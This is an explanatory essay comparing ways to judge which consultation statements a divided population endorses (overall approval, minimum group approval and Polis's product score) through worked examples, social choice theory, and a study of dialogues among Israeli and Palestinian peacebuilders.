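# Overall approval, agreement in every group, and bridging: how to validate statements of shared values

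## What is being compared, and why do the measures disagree?

Governments, companies and peace organisations sometimes want to know what a large and divided population holds in common. One way to find out is to have people vote agree, disagree or pass on a series of short statements. On many platforms, participants can also submit their own. The convener is the person or body that sets up the consultation, writes the first statements and moderates the rest. When voting closes, the convener must say which statements the population endorses.

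A convener can measure support for a statement by the share of all participants who approve it, by its approval within each opposing group, or by whether people who usually vote against one another both approve it. Different measures can produce different winners from the same votes. Consultations that use such votes are common enough for the choice of measure to matter. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) gathered usable data from 271 of them on one platform, Polis. He lists local and national governments from Finland to Taiwan among its users, along with the AI company Anthropic, which ran it with about a thousand US adults to draft a founding document for language models.

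### The vote matrix and the tests built on it

Every test starts from the vote matrix, a table with one row per participant, one column per statement and one vote in each cell. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, write agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Approving a statement means voting agree on it or, if it is a fact-checking note, rating it helpful.

Participants in a Polis conversation usually vote on only a fraction of the statements. Across the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed in detail, the medians were 332 participants, 128 statements and 32.5 votes per participant. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues found that the median Polis dataset in a public archive of voting data contained only 15.5% of the possible votes, counting one per participant per statement. A 68% approval figure in a Polis report therefore means 68% of the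 people who voted on that statement, who may be a small share of the participants. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses statistical inference to predict the missing votes from those it has. Its percentages therefore cover all participants, but are partly based on predicted votes.

The overall approval rate ignores who the voters are. The other tests need some account of the sides in a dispute, and most of them get it from opinion groups, meaning sets of participants whom the analyst treats as one side. A convener can name the groups in advance, by nationality or party for example, or let software find them in the votes. (In the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the nonprofit behind Polis grants that there is no one right way of finding them.)

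Three systems recur in the literature. Polis, an open-source platform first developed in 2012, sorts participants into groups by their votes and scores a statement by multiplying together its approval rates in all the groups. Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding since 2020, usually works with groups that the convener has named. It scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers rate them, and a note appears publicly only if it gets what *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes as cross-partisan support.

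Polis, Remesh and Community Notes all look for bridging, which is approval of a statement by people who otherwise tend to disagree. Any ranking that rewards bridging is a bridging-based ranking. A large difference is that only Community Notes computes its score without groups. Its model infers a line of disagreement from past ratings and places each rater along it. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that agreement therefore counts when it comes from raters with a history of disagreeing.

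### One set of votes, three winners

In this example, 100 people fall into two opinion groups, one of 70 and one of 30. Everyone votes on the same three statements, so no votes are missing.

| Statement | Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Overall approval rate | Minimum group approval | Product of group approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 3 | **68%** | 10% | 0.09 |
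| B | 42 | 18 | 60% | **60%** | 0.36 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60% | 43% | **0.43** |

Statement A has the highest overall approval because the larger group is nearly unanimous and big enough to determine the result by itself. It scores very poorly on both group measures because only 3 of the 30 people in the other group approve it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the purpose of the Polis score as countering a "tyranny of the majority".

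The choice between B and C is less obvious, since both have 60 approvers. Blair and colleagues use these two distributions to show that the Remesh and Polis scores reflect different ideas of an even split. Minimum group approval is highest when the groups approve at the same rate, and B has 60% in each. The product, for a fixed number of approvers, is highest when the groups contribute the same number of people, and C has 30 from each. The product ranks statements by the number of possible pairs with one approver from each group, which is 195 for A, 756 for B and 900 for C.

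The minimum and the product disagree sharply in this example, largely because the groups differ in size. With two groups of 50, both measures would put any two statements with the same number of approvers in the same order. The measures will often disagree less in real consultations. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from four Polis datasets with two groups each and found that the minimum and the product track each other closely. Statement A would still score poorly on either measure, even with equal groups, because one group rejects it.

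The table has no column for Community Notes because its score depends on how each of the 100 people voted on other statements, which the counts above do not include.

### What "endorsed" can mean

The measures disagree because they test different claims. A convener who calls a statement "endorsed" could mean at least three things: that most people accept it, that every side accepts it, or that everyone has been represented.

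If "most people accept this statement" means that more than half do, then the claim is true of A, B and C. A has the highest overall approval rate.

If the claim is that every side accepts a statement, with an approval threshold of one half in each group, only B qualifies. C has the highest product but fails because 40 of the 70 people in the larger group did not approve it. Coming first in any ranking shows only that a statement scored better than the others on offer, so a convener who wants to say that both sides accept C has to check its approval rate in each group.

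*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim of this kind properly. It reports a series of dialogues held in 2024 with more than 100 peacebuilders, among them Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The researchers used bridging scores only to select promising material. A language model then condensed that material into a few statements, and the participants voted again on the result. At least 84% of the participants on every side agreed with each final statement. The paper thus names the sides, gives a rate for the least favourable one, and bases that rate on a vote on the final wording.

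Community Notes supports a similar claim, but raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as agreeing with it, and the sides are positions on an inferred scale. A note's failure to win approval across that scale is not evidence that it is inaccurate. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) warns that such algorithms favour topics on which users can find consensus and may neglect contentious matters that are verifiably true or false.

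The claim that everyone has been represented differs from the other claims because, unless a statement is approved unanimously, only a list of statements can make it true. Publishing only A leaves 32 people without a statement they approved, and publishing only B or only C leaves 40.

### Scoring a statement and choosing a set

Suppose the convener may publish two of the three statements. The table does not show how much the approvers of one statement overlap with those of another, but it does limit how large or small the overlap can be.

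With A and C, all 30 people in the smaller group and at least 65 of the 70 in the larger one approve at least one statement, so at most 5 people approve neither. With A and B, between 9 and 17 people approve neither, most of them in the smaller group. With B and C, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 28, all in the larger group. The cautious choice is A and C, even though this pair leaves out B, the only statement that a majority in each group approves, and includes A, which is last on both group measures. A list can therefore represent nearly everyone without including any statement with majority approval in both groups.

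A ranking scores each statement separately, so taking the top few can select two wordings of one popular idea. Both score well, but the second adds nothing for the people the first left out. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, treats choosing a set of statements as electing a committee. Its best-known minimum standard for this is justified representation, which requires that if a sufficiently large group all approve some statement, at least one of them approves something in the chosen set. "Sufficiently large" means at least the number of participants divided by the number of places, which is 50 people here. The pair A and B meets that standard even if 17 people approve neither, because 17 is well short of 50. The standard is therefore much weaker than the literal claim that everyone has been represented.

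Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested how much this matters on Remesh data from samples of the US public, who had answered questions about protest and voted on one another's answers. On the two most contested questions, lists of the most approved answers left about as many people without any answer they approved of as random lists did, or more. Lists ranked by minimum approval across political groups consistently left fewer people out, and rules built on justified representation usually did best when the list was short. Remesh had inferred many of the votes, but the pattern also held in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly, where every vote was real.

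### Pass votes and missing people

The example has so far assumed that voters who do not approve a statement disapprove of it, and that the 100 voters are the whole population. Both assumptions usually fail, and this affects every measure.

Polis divides the agree votes on a statement by all votes cast on it, including passes, so a pass lowers approval as much as a disagreement does. If the 12 people in the smaller group who did not approve B had all passed, the table would stay the same under Polis's method. Leaving passes out of the denominator would raise B's approval in the smaller group to 18 out of 18, its product from 0.36 to 0.60, and its overall rate to 60 out of 88, or 68.2%, just ahead of A. B would then win on all three measures with the same votes.

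Passes are too common to ignore. The median participant in Gelauff's data passed on 9.5% of their votes, and the top tenth passed on 47% or more. It is hard to say what they meant, because the button in the Polis interface reads "Pass / Unsure" and covers indifference, doubt and failure to understand. Statements that moderators later rejected had drawn clearly more passes than comparable statements in the same conversation, without significantly more disagreement, which suggests that people often pass on a statement because it is unclear or beside the point. Passes can also affect the group measures by changing which group a person ends up in, because Polis places a pass halfway between agreement and disagreement when it maps participants. Konya and colleagues describe the model behind Community Notes for dialogue votes with only two values, agree and disagree, so a convener with passes in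 the data would have to turn them into one or the other or treat them as blanks.

The convener of a consultation largely decides who hears about it, and so who can vote. For the Taiwanese consultation on Uber described by Small and colleagues, the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider mix of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after Polis dropped everyone who had cast fewer than seven votes. These decisions may have been sensible, but they do not produce a random sample of Taiwan. Gelauff points out that Polis also identifies participants by a browser cookie, so one person can be counted as several participants.

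Reaching one group more easily than another can change which statement has the highest overall approval. Suppose the two groups in the example are equally large in the population, but the group of 30 was harder to reach. Weighting the groups equally gives A an overall approval of 51%, B 60% and C 71%, so C wins instead of A. The minimum and the product do not change, because they use only the approval rates within each group. Konya and colleagues found a score that does not depend on group sizes attractive because they expected unequal numbers from the Israeli and Palestinian sides and did not want to turn anyone away to even them up.

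That protection does not correct for unrepresentative participants within a group. If the 30 who came are the more conciliatory members of their side, the approval rate for that side is wrong, and the group scores contain the same error. When software identifies the groups from the votes, a side that stayed away forms no group, so its objections cannot lower any score. Community Notes has a similar problem, because its scale of viewpoints comes from the people who chose to rate notes. Even the figure of 84% on every side describes peacebuilders who were willing to join a dialogue in the middle of a war, so it does not show what Israelis and Palestinians in general think.

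## What does an overall approval rate reward?

An overall approval rate counts every participant's vote equally. One more approver raises statement A by one percentage point, whether that person belongs to the group of 70 or the group of 30. With the product of group approvals, another approver from the larger group would add 3 to A's possible pairs across the groups, while another from the smaller group would add 65. Defenders of the overall rate think this unequal weighting needs a justification.

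### May's theorem

The best-known formal support for counting everyone equally is May's (1952) theorem about choosing between two options, x and y. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, each person votes for x (+1), votes for y (−1) or is indifferent (0), much as Polis codes agree, disagree and pass. Under simple majority rule, the option with more votes wins, and an equal number of votes is a tie.

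May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must be decisive, meaning that it gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when two people exchange votes. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when everyone reverses their vote, so that the rule favours neither option. Positive responsiveness requires an option that is tied or winning to win outright if one person moves towards it and nobody else changes their vote.

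The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes of each kind matters. Suppose x and y have equal numbers of votes. Reversing every vote leaves these numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse too, so it must be a tie. If one person then moves towards x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and further moves towards x keep it the winner. The same reasoning holds for y.

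In a consultation, the two options are to endorse a statement or not. A test that requires approval from at least half of each group breaks anonymity. For example, statement B passes and statement C fails, but B becomes C if 12 approvers in the larger group swap votes with the 12 non-approvers in the smaller one.

A percentage threshold can also depart from May's rule. If 45 people agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 25 pass, it wins under simple majority rule. A convener who requires agreement from more than half of all voters, including those who pass, would reject it because only 45% agree. The convener would also reject it if 30 agreed and 45 disagreed, so this threshold breaks neutrality.

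How much the theorem proves depends on how attractive its conditions are. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) calls it a formal definition that becomes an argument only once someone has defended each condition. May himself accepted that people might give up neutrality to entrench constitutional rights. The theorem also covers only two options, so it supports a yes or no verdict on each statement but does not show that the statement with the most approvers should rank first.

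Saunders adds that May considered only rules without an element of chance. In what Saunders calls lottery voting, everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Every voter has the same chance of casting the deciding ballot, but the majority does not always win. The example shows that treating voters equally does not logically require majority rule, although a convener could hardly call a statement endorsed because of one random ballot.

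### The Rae-Taylor argument

A different argument starts from the interests of a single voter. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a committee member who must choose a voting rule without knowing what the committee will vote on. The rule sets how many members must agree for a proposal to pass. She loses when a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes.

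Rae assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to vote yes as no, and that every issue matters equally to everyone. If it is also equally bad for a member when a proposal she supports fails and when one she opposes passes, majority rule gives her the lowest chance of losing. Taylor proved the general result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969).

In a committee of five where three votes pass a proposal, a member gets her way 11 times in 16, because at least two of the other four must vote as she does. If the committee required unanimity, she could block every proposal she opposed, but those she supported would pass only once in 16 times. Overall, she would get her way 17 times in 32, just over half. Rae's explanation is that a rule stricter than majority lets a minority block a proposal that the majority supports, while a looser rule lets a minority pass one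 that the majority opposes.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful in a consultation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Democracy*, the argument depends on people not knowing how often they will be in the majority and having no special preference for the status quo. Rae recognised that a conservative might mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. Participants may similarly mind a report that wrongly attributes a value to them more than one that omits a value they hold. If so, they have a reason to want a threshold above one half.

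The assumption of independent votes is even harder to defend, because opinion groups consist of people who tend to vote alike. Rae noticed that if three members of the committee of five settle each issue among themselves by majority and then vote as a bloc, each of the three gets their way 12 times in 16. The other two get their way 8 times in 16, the same as if a coin toss decided each issue, even though all five still have one vote each.

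### The minority that always loses

On statement A, 65 of the 70 people in the larger group get the result they voted for, against 3 of the 30 in the smaller group. Losing one vote is no great grievance, but the losses add up if every statement in the consultation divides people this way. Someone who did not know which group she would belong to would then have a 68% chance of being on the winning side of each vote, the highest chance that any way of deciding those statements could give her. If she knew that she belonged to the smaller group, she would expect to lose nine times in ten.

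Saunders illustrates this problem of the persistent minority with a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about economic efficiency and the rest also value beauty and the environment. If they vote on four matters such as street cleaning and tree planting, the larger group wins all four. Settling each by a coin toss would give the smaller group two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Saunders concludes that fairness calls for something closer to proportion, which matters more for how a convener puts together a set of statements than for how to score a single statement.

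Philosophers disagree about what the minority's complaint is. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote repeatedly on white supremacy, always along racial lines. Each vote has equal weight, yet the black voters plainly have an objection. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that each member of such a minority has less power than each member of the majority, because majority members can count on many others to want the same thing.

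Ingham and Kolodny reply that a white voter who voted against white supremacy would have lost too. They compare the majority voter to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. This seems right about individual votes, but it leaves open other explanations of the complaint: the minority's preferences repeatedly go unmet, the resulting policies oppress them, and white voters have more power as a group.

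These explanations call for different remedies. If the wrong is that policies are oppressive, rights can address it directly. If the wrong is that the minority's preferences always go unmet, the minority needs to get some of the outcomes it prefers. A test of approval within each group follows naturally only from the complaint about the power of groups.

A consultation that only reports values does not bind the people who were outvoted, so the harm is usually smaller than in these examples. But it could still publish ten statements like A as the values of a whole population even though, for each one, 27 of the 30 people in one group declined to approve it.

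### Intensity and supermajorities

A yes/no count also does not measure how much people care. Suppose the 32 people who did not approve A all oppose it, and care three times as much as the 68 who did. If each supporter's concern counts as one unit, there are 68 units in favor of endorsing A and 96 against, but its approval rate is still 68%. The group measures use the same yes/no votes, so they do not measure intensity either.

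Turnout can partly make up for this in elections. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* presents a model in which voting is voluntary and takes effort, so the side with more at stake turns out at a higher rate. In large elections, majority rule then selects the option with the greater total benefit. This probably does not carry over to Polis, where the software chooses which statement a participant sees next, so the number of votes on a statement is a poor guide to how much people care about it.

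A convener worried about the smaller group might instead require a supermajority, meaning approval from well over half of the participants. The table applies several thresholds to the example of 100 people.

| Approvers required | Fewest who must come from the group of 30 | Non-approvers needed to block | Statements that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 50 | A, B, C |
| 67 | 0 | 34 | A |
| 71 | 1 | 30 | None |
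| 86 | 16 | 15 | None |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | None |

A two-thirds threshold makes matters worse here, because it removes B and C and keeps A. The larger group has 70 people, so it can pass a statement alone unless the threshold is above 70%. Even then, 71 approvers may include only one person from the smaller group. The convener must require 86 approvers to guarantee that a majority of the smaller group approves, and any 15 people can then block a statement.

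Those 15 people need not belong to the smaller group. At a threshold of 71, a statement passes if all 70 people in the larger group and one person in the smaller group approve it. A statement approved by 40 people in the larger group and all 30 in the smaller group fails, although it has a majority in both. A supermajority rule keeps May's anonymity condition, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out. It gives up neutrality because it favors whoever opposes the statement. In the model of costly voting, a two-thirds rule gives opponents' preferences four times the weight of supporters'.

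Higher thresholds also make agreement harder to reach. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the harm that a group's decisions may do to a person against the time and effort of reaching agreement. As a rule approaches unanimity, the risk of an imposed decision falls towards zero, but the time and effort spent bargaining grow very large. In a consultation, a high threshold may lead to more rounds of drafting, vaguer statements or no approved statements at all.

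The right threshold also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With a split of 55 to 45, a threshold above 55% would stop the larger group from passing a statement alone, while a split of 80 to 20 would require one above 80%. A convener who knows enough about the groups to set the threshold could look at approval within each one instead.

### How majoritarians reply

Defenders of majority rule doubt that most minorities are persistent. When a society divides differently on different issues, people who lose one vote can expect to win others, and Saunders accepts that majority rule may well be preferable then. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further, arguing that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn.

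McGann's argument works best for a legislature that can return to an issue. In a consultation that closes and publishes its list, the losers get no second vote. The convener can check whether coalitions shift between statements by calculating from the vote matrix how often members of each group voted with the majority. Similar rates for both groups would support the majoritarian reply, while figures like the 93% and 10% on statement A, repeated across the consultation, would count heavily against it.

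Another reply is that any departure from majority rule gives some people's votes more effect than others'. This claim is too broad, since lottery voting and supermajority rules treat voters alike, but it is accurate about the product of group approvals, where one more approver of A from the smaller group adds over 20 times as many pairs as one more from the larger group. Abizadeh answers that real equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, but this answer relies on an account of individual power that Ingham and Kolodny's criticism weakens.

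Majoritarians can accept some limits on majorities. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts institutions that protect rights and the democratic process, but objects to those that let partisan minorities systematically thwart electoral majorities. Critics of group tests similarly object that these tests can give a small group a veto.

One suggestion, therefore, is to protect minorities through rights and use majority rule for everything else. *When Should the Majority Rule?* describes liberal democracy as a combination of majority rule and minority rights. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that both rest on the principle of public equality, which gives everyone an equal say but also supports liberal rights, and so limits what a majority may decide.

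Rights work well as a safeguard in the vote on white supremacy, which no majority should be able to pass, however large. They help much less when people lose every vote on street cleaning and tree planting, and Saunders argues that protecting a permanent minority's basic rights is not enough. Rights also can't settle whether a value is shared. If statement A violates nobody's rights, a convener may have good reason to act on it, but the smaller group has still not endorsed it.

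## What does requiring agreement from every group reward?

A test based on each group's approval rate would stop the larger group from passing statement A by itself. Remesh and Polis both use such a test, but they combine these rates differently.

### The minimum and the product

Suppose there are k groups, and a₁ is the share of group 1 that approves a statement, a₂ the share of group 2, and so on. Remesh takes the lowest of these shares:

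minimum group approval = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used this score to find points of consensus among the US public when drafting guidelines for AI assistants. They compare it to the egalitarian rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a society should be judged by how its worst-off member fares, but the score uses groups instead of individuals.

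The score depends only on the group with the lowest approval. Statement A would still score 10% if only 7 people in the larger group approved of it, instead of 65.

Polis multiplies the groups' rates together, after adjusting each one slightly:

product of group approvals = (approvals₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × … × (approvalsₖ + 1)/(votesₖ + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project explains that the added 1 and 2 set a group's rate to one half when nobody in it has voted, and prevent division by zero. This adjustment, called smoothing, also reduces the effect of the first few votes, so that one approval from one vote counts as two-thirds instead of 100%. It makes little difference in groups of 70 and 30. The smoothed products are 0.11 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.42 for C, compared with 0.09, 0.36 and 0.43 without smoothing. The calculations below use unsmoothed rates unless otherwise noted.

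Smoothing matters much more when votes are few. With two groups, a statement that nobody has voted on scores ½ × ½ = 0.25, more than twice A's score. The convener should therefore check that each group has cast a reasonable number of votes before relying on the ranking. A group can also lower a score further when more of its members vote. If nobody in the group approves, its rate is 1/5 with three voters and 1/32 with 30.

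Another problem is that the minimum tends to be too low when few members of each group vote, because it is the approval rate of whichever group happened to vote least favourably. Suppose 80% of the members of every group would approve a statement, but only ten randomly chosen members of each group vote on it. The lowest observed rate would average about 73% with two groups and 65% with five.

### Why product scores are hard to compare

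Each additional group multiplies the score by a number below one, unless that group approves unanimously. The score therefore falls as the number of groups rises, even if every group is equally favourable.

| Number of groups | Product if 80% of each group approves | Approval needed in each group for a product of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 91% |

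Because the score is the product of the groups' approval rates, 0.33 could mean 80% approval in each of five groups or 57% in each of two. Ranking statements within a single consultation still makes sense, because they all face the same groups, but comparing scores or setting one pass mark across consultations with different numbers of groups does not. A convener could correct for this by taking the square root of the product for two groups and the fifth root for five, so that 80% approval in every group would score 80% in both cases.

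Konya and colleagues reported support for the 2023 guidelines in 19 groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, so most participants belonged to several groups. The guidelines on vaccine information had 78% support overall and at least 72% in every group, with the lowest support among Republicans. Multiplying the 19 groups' rates together would still give a score of only about 0.01.

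If the product of the groups' approval rates is above 0.5, more than half the voters in every group approved the statement, with or without smoothing. This is because the other groups' rates can't exceed 100%, so no group's rate can be lower than the product. However, majority approval in every group doesn't guarantee a product above 0.5. B has 60% approval in both groups, and its product is only 0.36.

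### Equal rates or equal numbers

The comparison of B and C showed that, for a fixed number of approvers, the minimum is highest when the groups approve at equal rates, while the product is highest when equal numbers of people from each group approve. Blair and colleagues call the first ideal proportionality and the second connectivity, and prove that each formula favours its ideal in general.

The overall approval rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size. If 60% of everyone approves a statement and one group's rate is above 60%, another group's rate must be below it. The lowest group rate can therefore reach 60% only if every group is at 60%, as they are for B.

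Suppose x of the 60 approvers come from the larger group and 60 − x from the smaller one. The product of the two groups' approval rates is then x/70 × (60 − x)/30. The group sizes are fixed, so the product is highest when x × (60 − x) is highest, which happens at x = 30, as in statement C.

When more people approve a statement, the smaller group may be too small to make up half of them. If 80 people approve, the product is highest, at 0.71, when they include all 30 members of the smaller group and 50 members of the larger one. Approval of 80% in each group gives 0.64. The product thus favours a statement that everyone in the smaller group accepts over one that both groups accept at equal rates.

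The measures also treat disapproval differently. Blair and colleagues compare C, which has unequal groups, with a case where two groups of 50 supply 30 approvers each. Moving from C to the equal groups lowers the product from 0.43 to 0.36 but raises the minimum from 43% to 60%. The only real change is that the 40 non-approvers, who all belong to one group in C, are split evenly between the two groups.

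It is unclear which case shows broader agreement. If approval from people on different sides deserves extra credit, disapproval from both sides might deserve extra concern, which would support the product's ordering. But 40 dissatisfied people on one side may share a grievance, and the minimum reflects that better. Blair and colleagues leave the question open and propose a measure that ignores how the non-approvers are divided between the groups. It expresses each group's approvers as a share of the whole population, multiplies the two shares, and multiplies the result by four so that the maximum score is 1. Both cases score 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36.

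A convener who wants to say that every side accepts a statement should use the minimum, because it is the approval rate in the least favourable group. The product is easier to defend as a way of finding statements whose supporters come from a mix of groups. Unlike these two measures, a third formula in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* rewards agreement whether the groups approve or reject a statement. It adds the product of the two approval rates to the product of the two disapproval rates, so a statement that both groups unanimously rejected would get the top score of 1. That could help a convener who wants to know what the groups jointly oppose, but it can't identify the statements they endorse.

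### Settings between overall approval and the minimum

Blair and colleagues describe a family of measures, called the weighted p-mean, that runs from overall approval to the minimum. For two groups that make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the population, it is:

Mₚ = (w₁ × a₁^p + w₂ × a₂^p)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much a low approval rate in one group lowers the score. At p = 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate. As p falls, the group with the lower rate counts for more, and at minus infinity only the lowest rate matters. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ replaces it there. Values above 1 would reward uneven approval across groups, so Blair and colleagues exclude them.

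At p = 0, statement A scores 0.93^0.7 × 0.10^0.3, or about 0.48. Statement B scores 0.60 at every value of p because its two rates are the same.

| Value of p | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall approval) | **0.68** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.48 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.43 |

A and B tie when p is about 0.54, so a moderate concern for the smaller group is enough to put B ahead. C never beats B when p is below 1, because both have the same number of approvers and this family of measures always scores equal approval rates higher in that case. At p = 0 the measure resembles the Polis product, but it weights each group by its size. With two equally large groups it ranks statements exactly as the product does, but with groups of 70 and 30 it puts B first and the product puts C first.

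Konya and colleagues had proposed a different adjustable measure in 2023 because they thought the minimum captured only a narrow notion of consensus. Their score is a weighted average of the groups' approval rates, in which the weight of group j is:

e^(α × (b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

Here b is the lowest approval rate in any group and sⱼ is group j's share of the population. Raising α shifts weight towards groups that approve less. β sets how much a group's size affects its weight, which is proportional to size when β = 1 and doesn't depend on size when β = 0.

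| α | β | What the score measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall approval | **0.68** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | ½ | Average weighted by the square root of group size | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.65** |
| 1 | 1 | Average that leans towards the less favourable group | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.54 |
| Extremely large | 0 | Minimum group approval | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.43 |

Each of the three statements wins at some setting, so a convener who chose α and β after seeing the votes could choose the winner. Konya and colleagues consider the appropriate setting an open question and think it may vary with the situation. The convener should at least announce the setting before voting begins.

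The formula also has a flaw that the p-mean does not: at some settings, gaining approvers can lower a statement's score. With α = 5 and β = 1, statement A scores 0.13, but it would score 0.20 if only 35 people in the larger group approved it instead of 65. The extra approval reduces the larger group's weight so much that the average moves towards the smaller group's 10%. This would be hard to explain to participants.

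### The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders were an unusually hard test of minimum group approval. Konya and colleagues ran them from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. They counted Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, so a statement could not score well without that group's approval. They did this because dividing participants only into Israelis and Palestinians risked marginalising people who may not fully identify with either.

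About 100 people took part in the first phase, in which each side held its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first, so they had no reassuring results from the others to build on. The organisers thought this was fair given the imbalance of power. Participants described their values, the future they wanted and their "red lines", meaning acts they would not commit or would not accept from the other side. Some answers matched across the sides. For example, Israeli Jews said they would not cross the line into talk of deporting Palestinians, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement. The organisers shared such results with all sides before inviting them to a joint dialogue, which about 120 people joined.

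In each dialogue, participants answered questions in their own words and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Remesh predicted the remaining votes. The researchers kept the answers whose lowest approval in any group passed a threshold, and added others that did well on the Community Notes model. They added these because they were also looking at groups defined by age, gender and religiosity. With so many groups, one low prediction, perhaps a wrong one, could eliminate an answer that bridged the main divide.

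A language model produced short statements from these answers, and local language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed them. Participants then rated each final statement on a five-point scale, and only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as approval. They also ranked the statements within each list. The ranking below comes from repeatedly eliminating the statement with the fewest first-place rankings, with each side's preferences counting equally.

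| Addressed to | Statement, in brief | Lowest approval on any side | Participants' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| World leaders | Recognise the trauma of both sides | 90% | 2 |
| World leaders | International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 4 |
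| World leaders | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

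Readers can't tell from these figures which side was least favourable or how far apart the sides were. For the demand to end the occupation, the other two sides could have been at 85% or 100%. The researchers withheld each side's rates so that nobody could use them to sow division. They also published only the joint statements they meant for outside audiences, so the study can't show how often the sides failed to agree.

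Minimum approval poorly predicted what participants cared about most. The demand to end the occupation had the lowest minimum of all ten statements, yet participants ranked it second in its list. Self-determination had the highest minimum but ranked fourth. In the list for world leaders, every side ranked the ceasefire first, although three of the other four demands had higher minimum approval. A convener who wants to report priorities as well as points of agreement therefore needs a separate vote for them.

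### A veto for small groups

Requiring agreement from every group lets a small group block a statement. If at least half of each group must approve, 16 people in the group of 30 can defeat a statement that the other 84 participants support. In a group of five, three people could defeat a statement that the other 97 support. Konya and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the minimum approval across groups is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment". They also noted that their process has no direct answer when the groups do not agree but someone must still make a decision, and suggested using a different measure in that case, such as a simple count of approvals.

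If blocked proposals leave things as they are, the power to block them favours whoever benefits from the status quo. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this problem in institutions where any member can veto a proposal. Each member has a limit on how much it will let a proposal demand, so the lowest limit determines what can pass, no matter how many members would accept more. A proposer can avoid a veto by asking for less.

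They then examined the meetings of the states that govern Antarctica by consensus. Among the 366 proposals they compared, 80% of those revising an existing arrangement led to a measure adopted at the same meeting, compared with 38% of those for something new. In 2025, for example, the states adopted a revised management plan for one emperor penguin colony but still disagreed about special protection for the species. The states more often deferred proposals for something new, or agreed to them without adopting a formal measure, than recorded a failure to agree.

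This pattern fits the objection but does not prove that the veto caused the gap. New proposals may be more controversial or less well prepared than revisions, so they might do worse under majority rule too. The Antarctic rule is also easier to satisfy than minimum group approval in one respect, because a member can let a proposal through by staying silent, whereas a participant who passes on a Polis statement lowers its approval rate. A consultation that requires approval from every group could therefore block more than a consensus of states does.

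How much this matters depends on what the convener does with a statement that fails. Suppose the consultation also asks about the opposite of A, and everyone who did not approve A approves the opposite. The opposite would have 90% approval in the smaller group and only 7% in the larger one, a lower minimum than A's 10%, so neither statement would have agreement from both groups. If A proposes a change, its failure gives the convener no reason to report that the participants want things to stay as they are.

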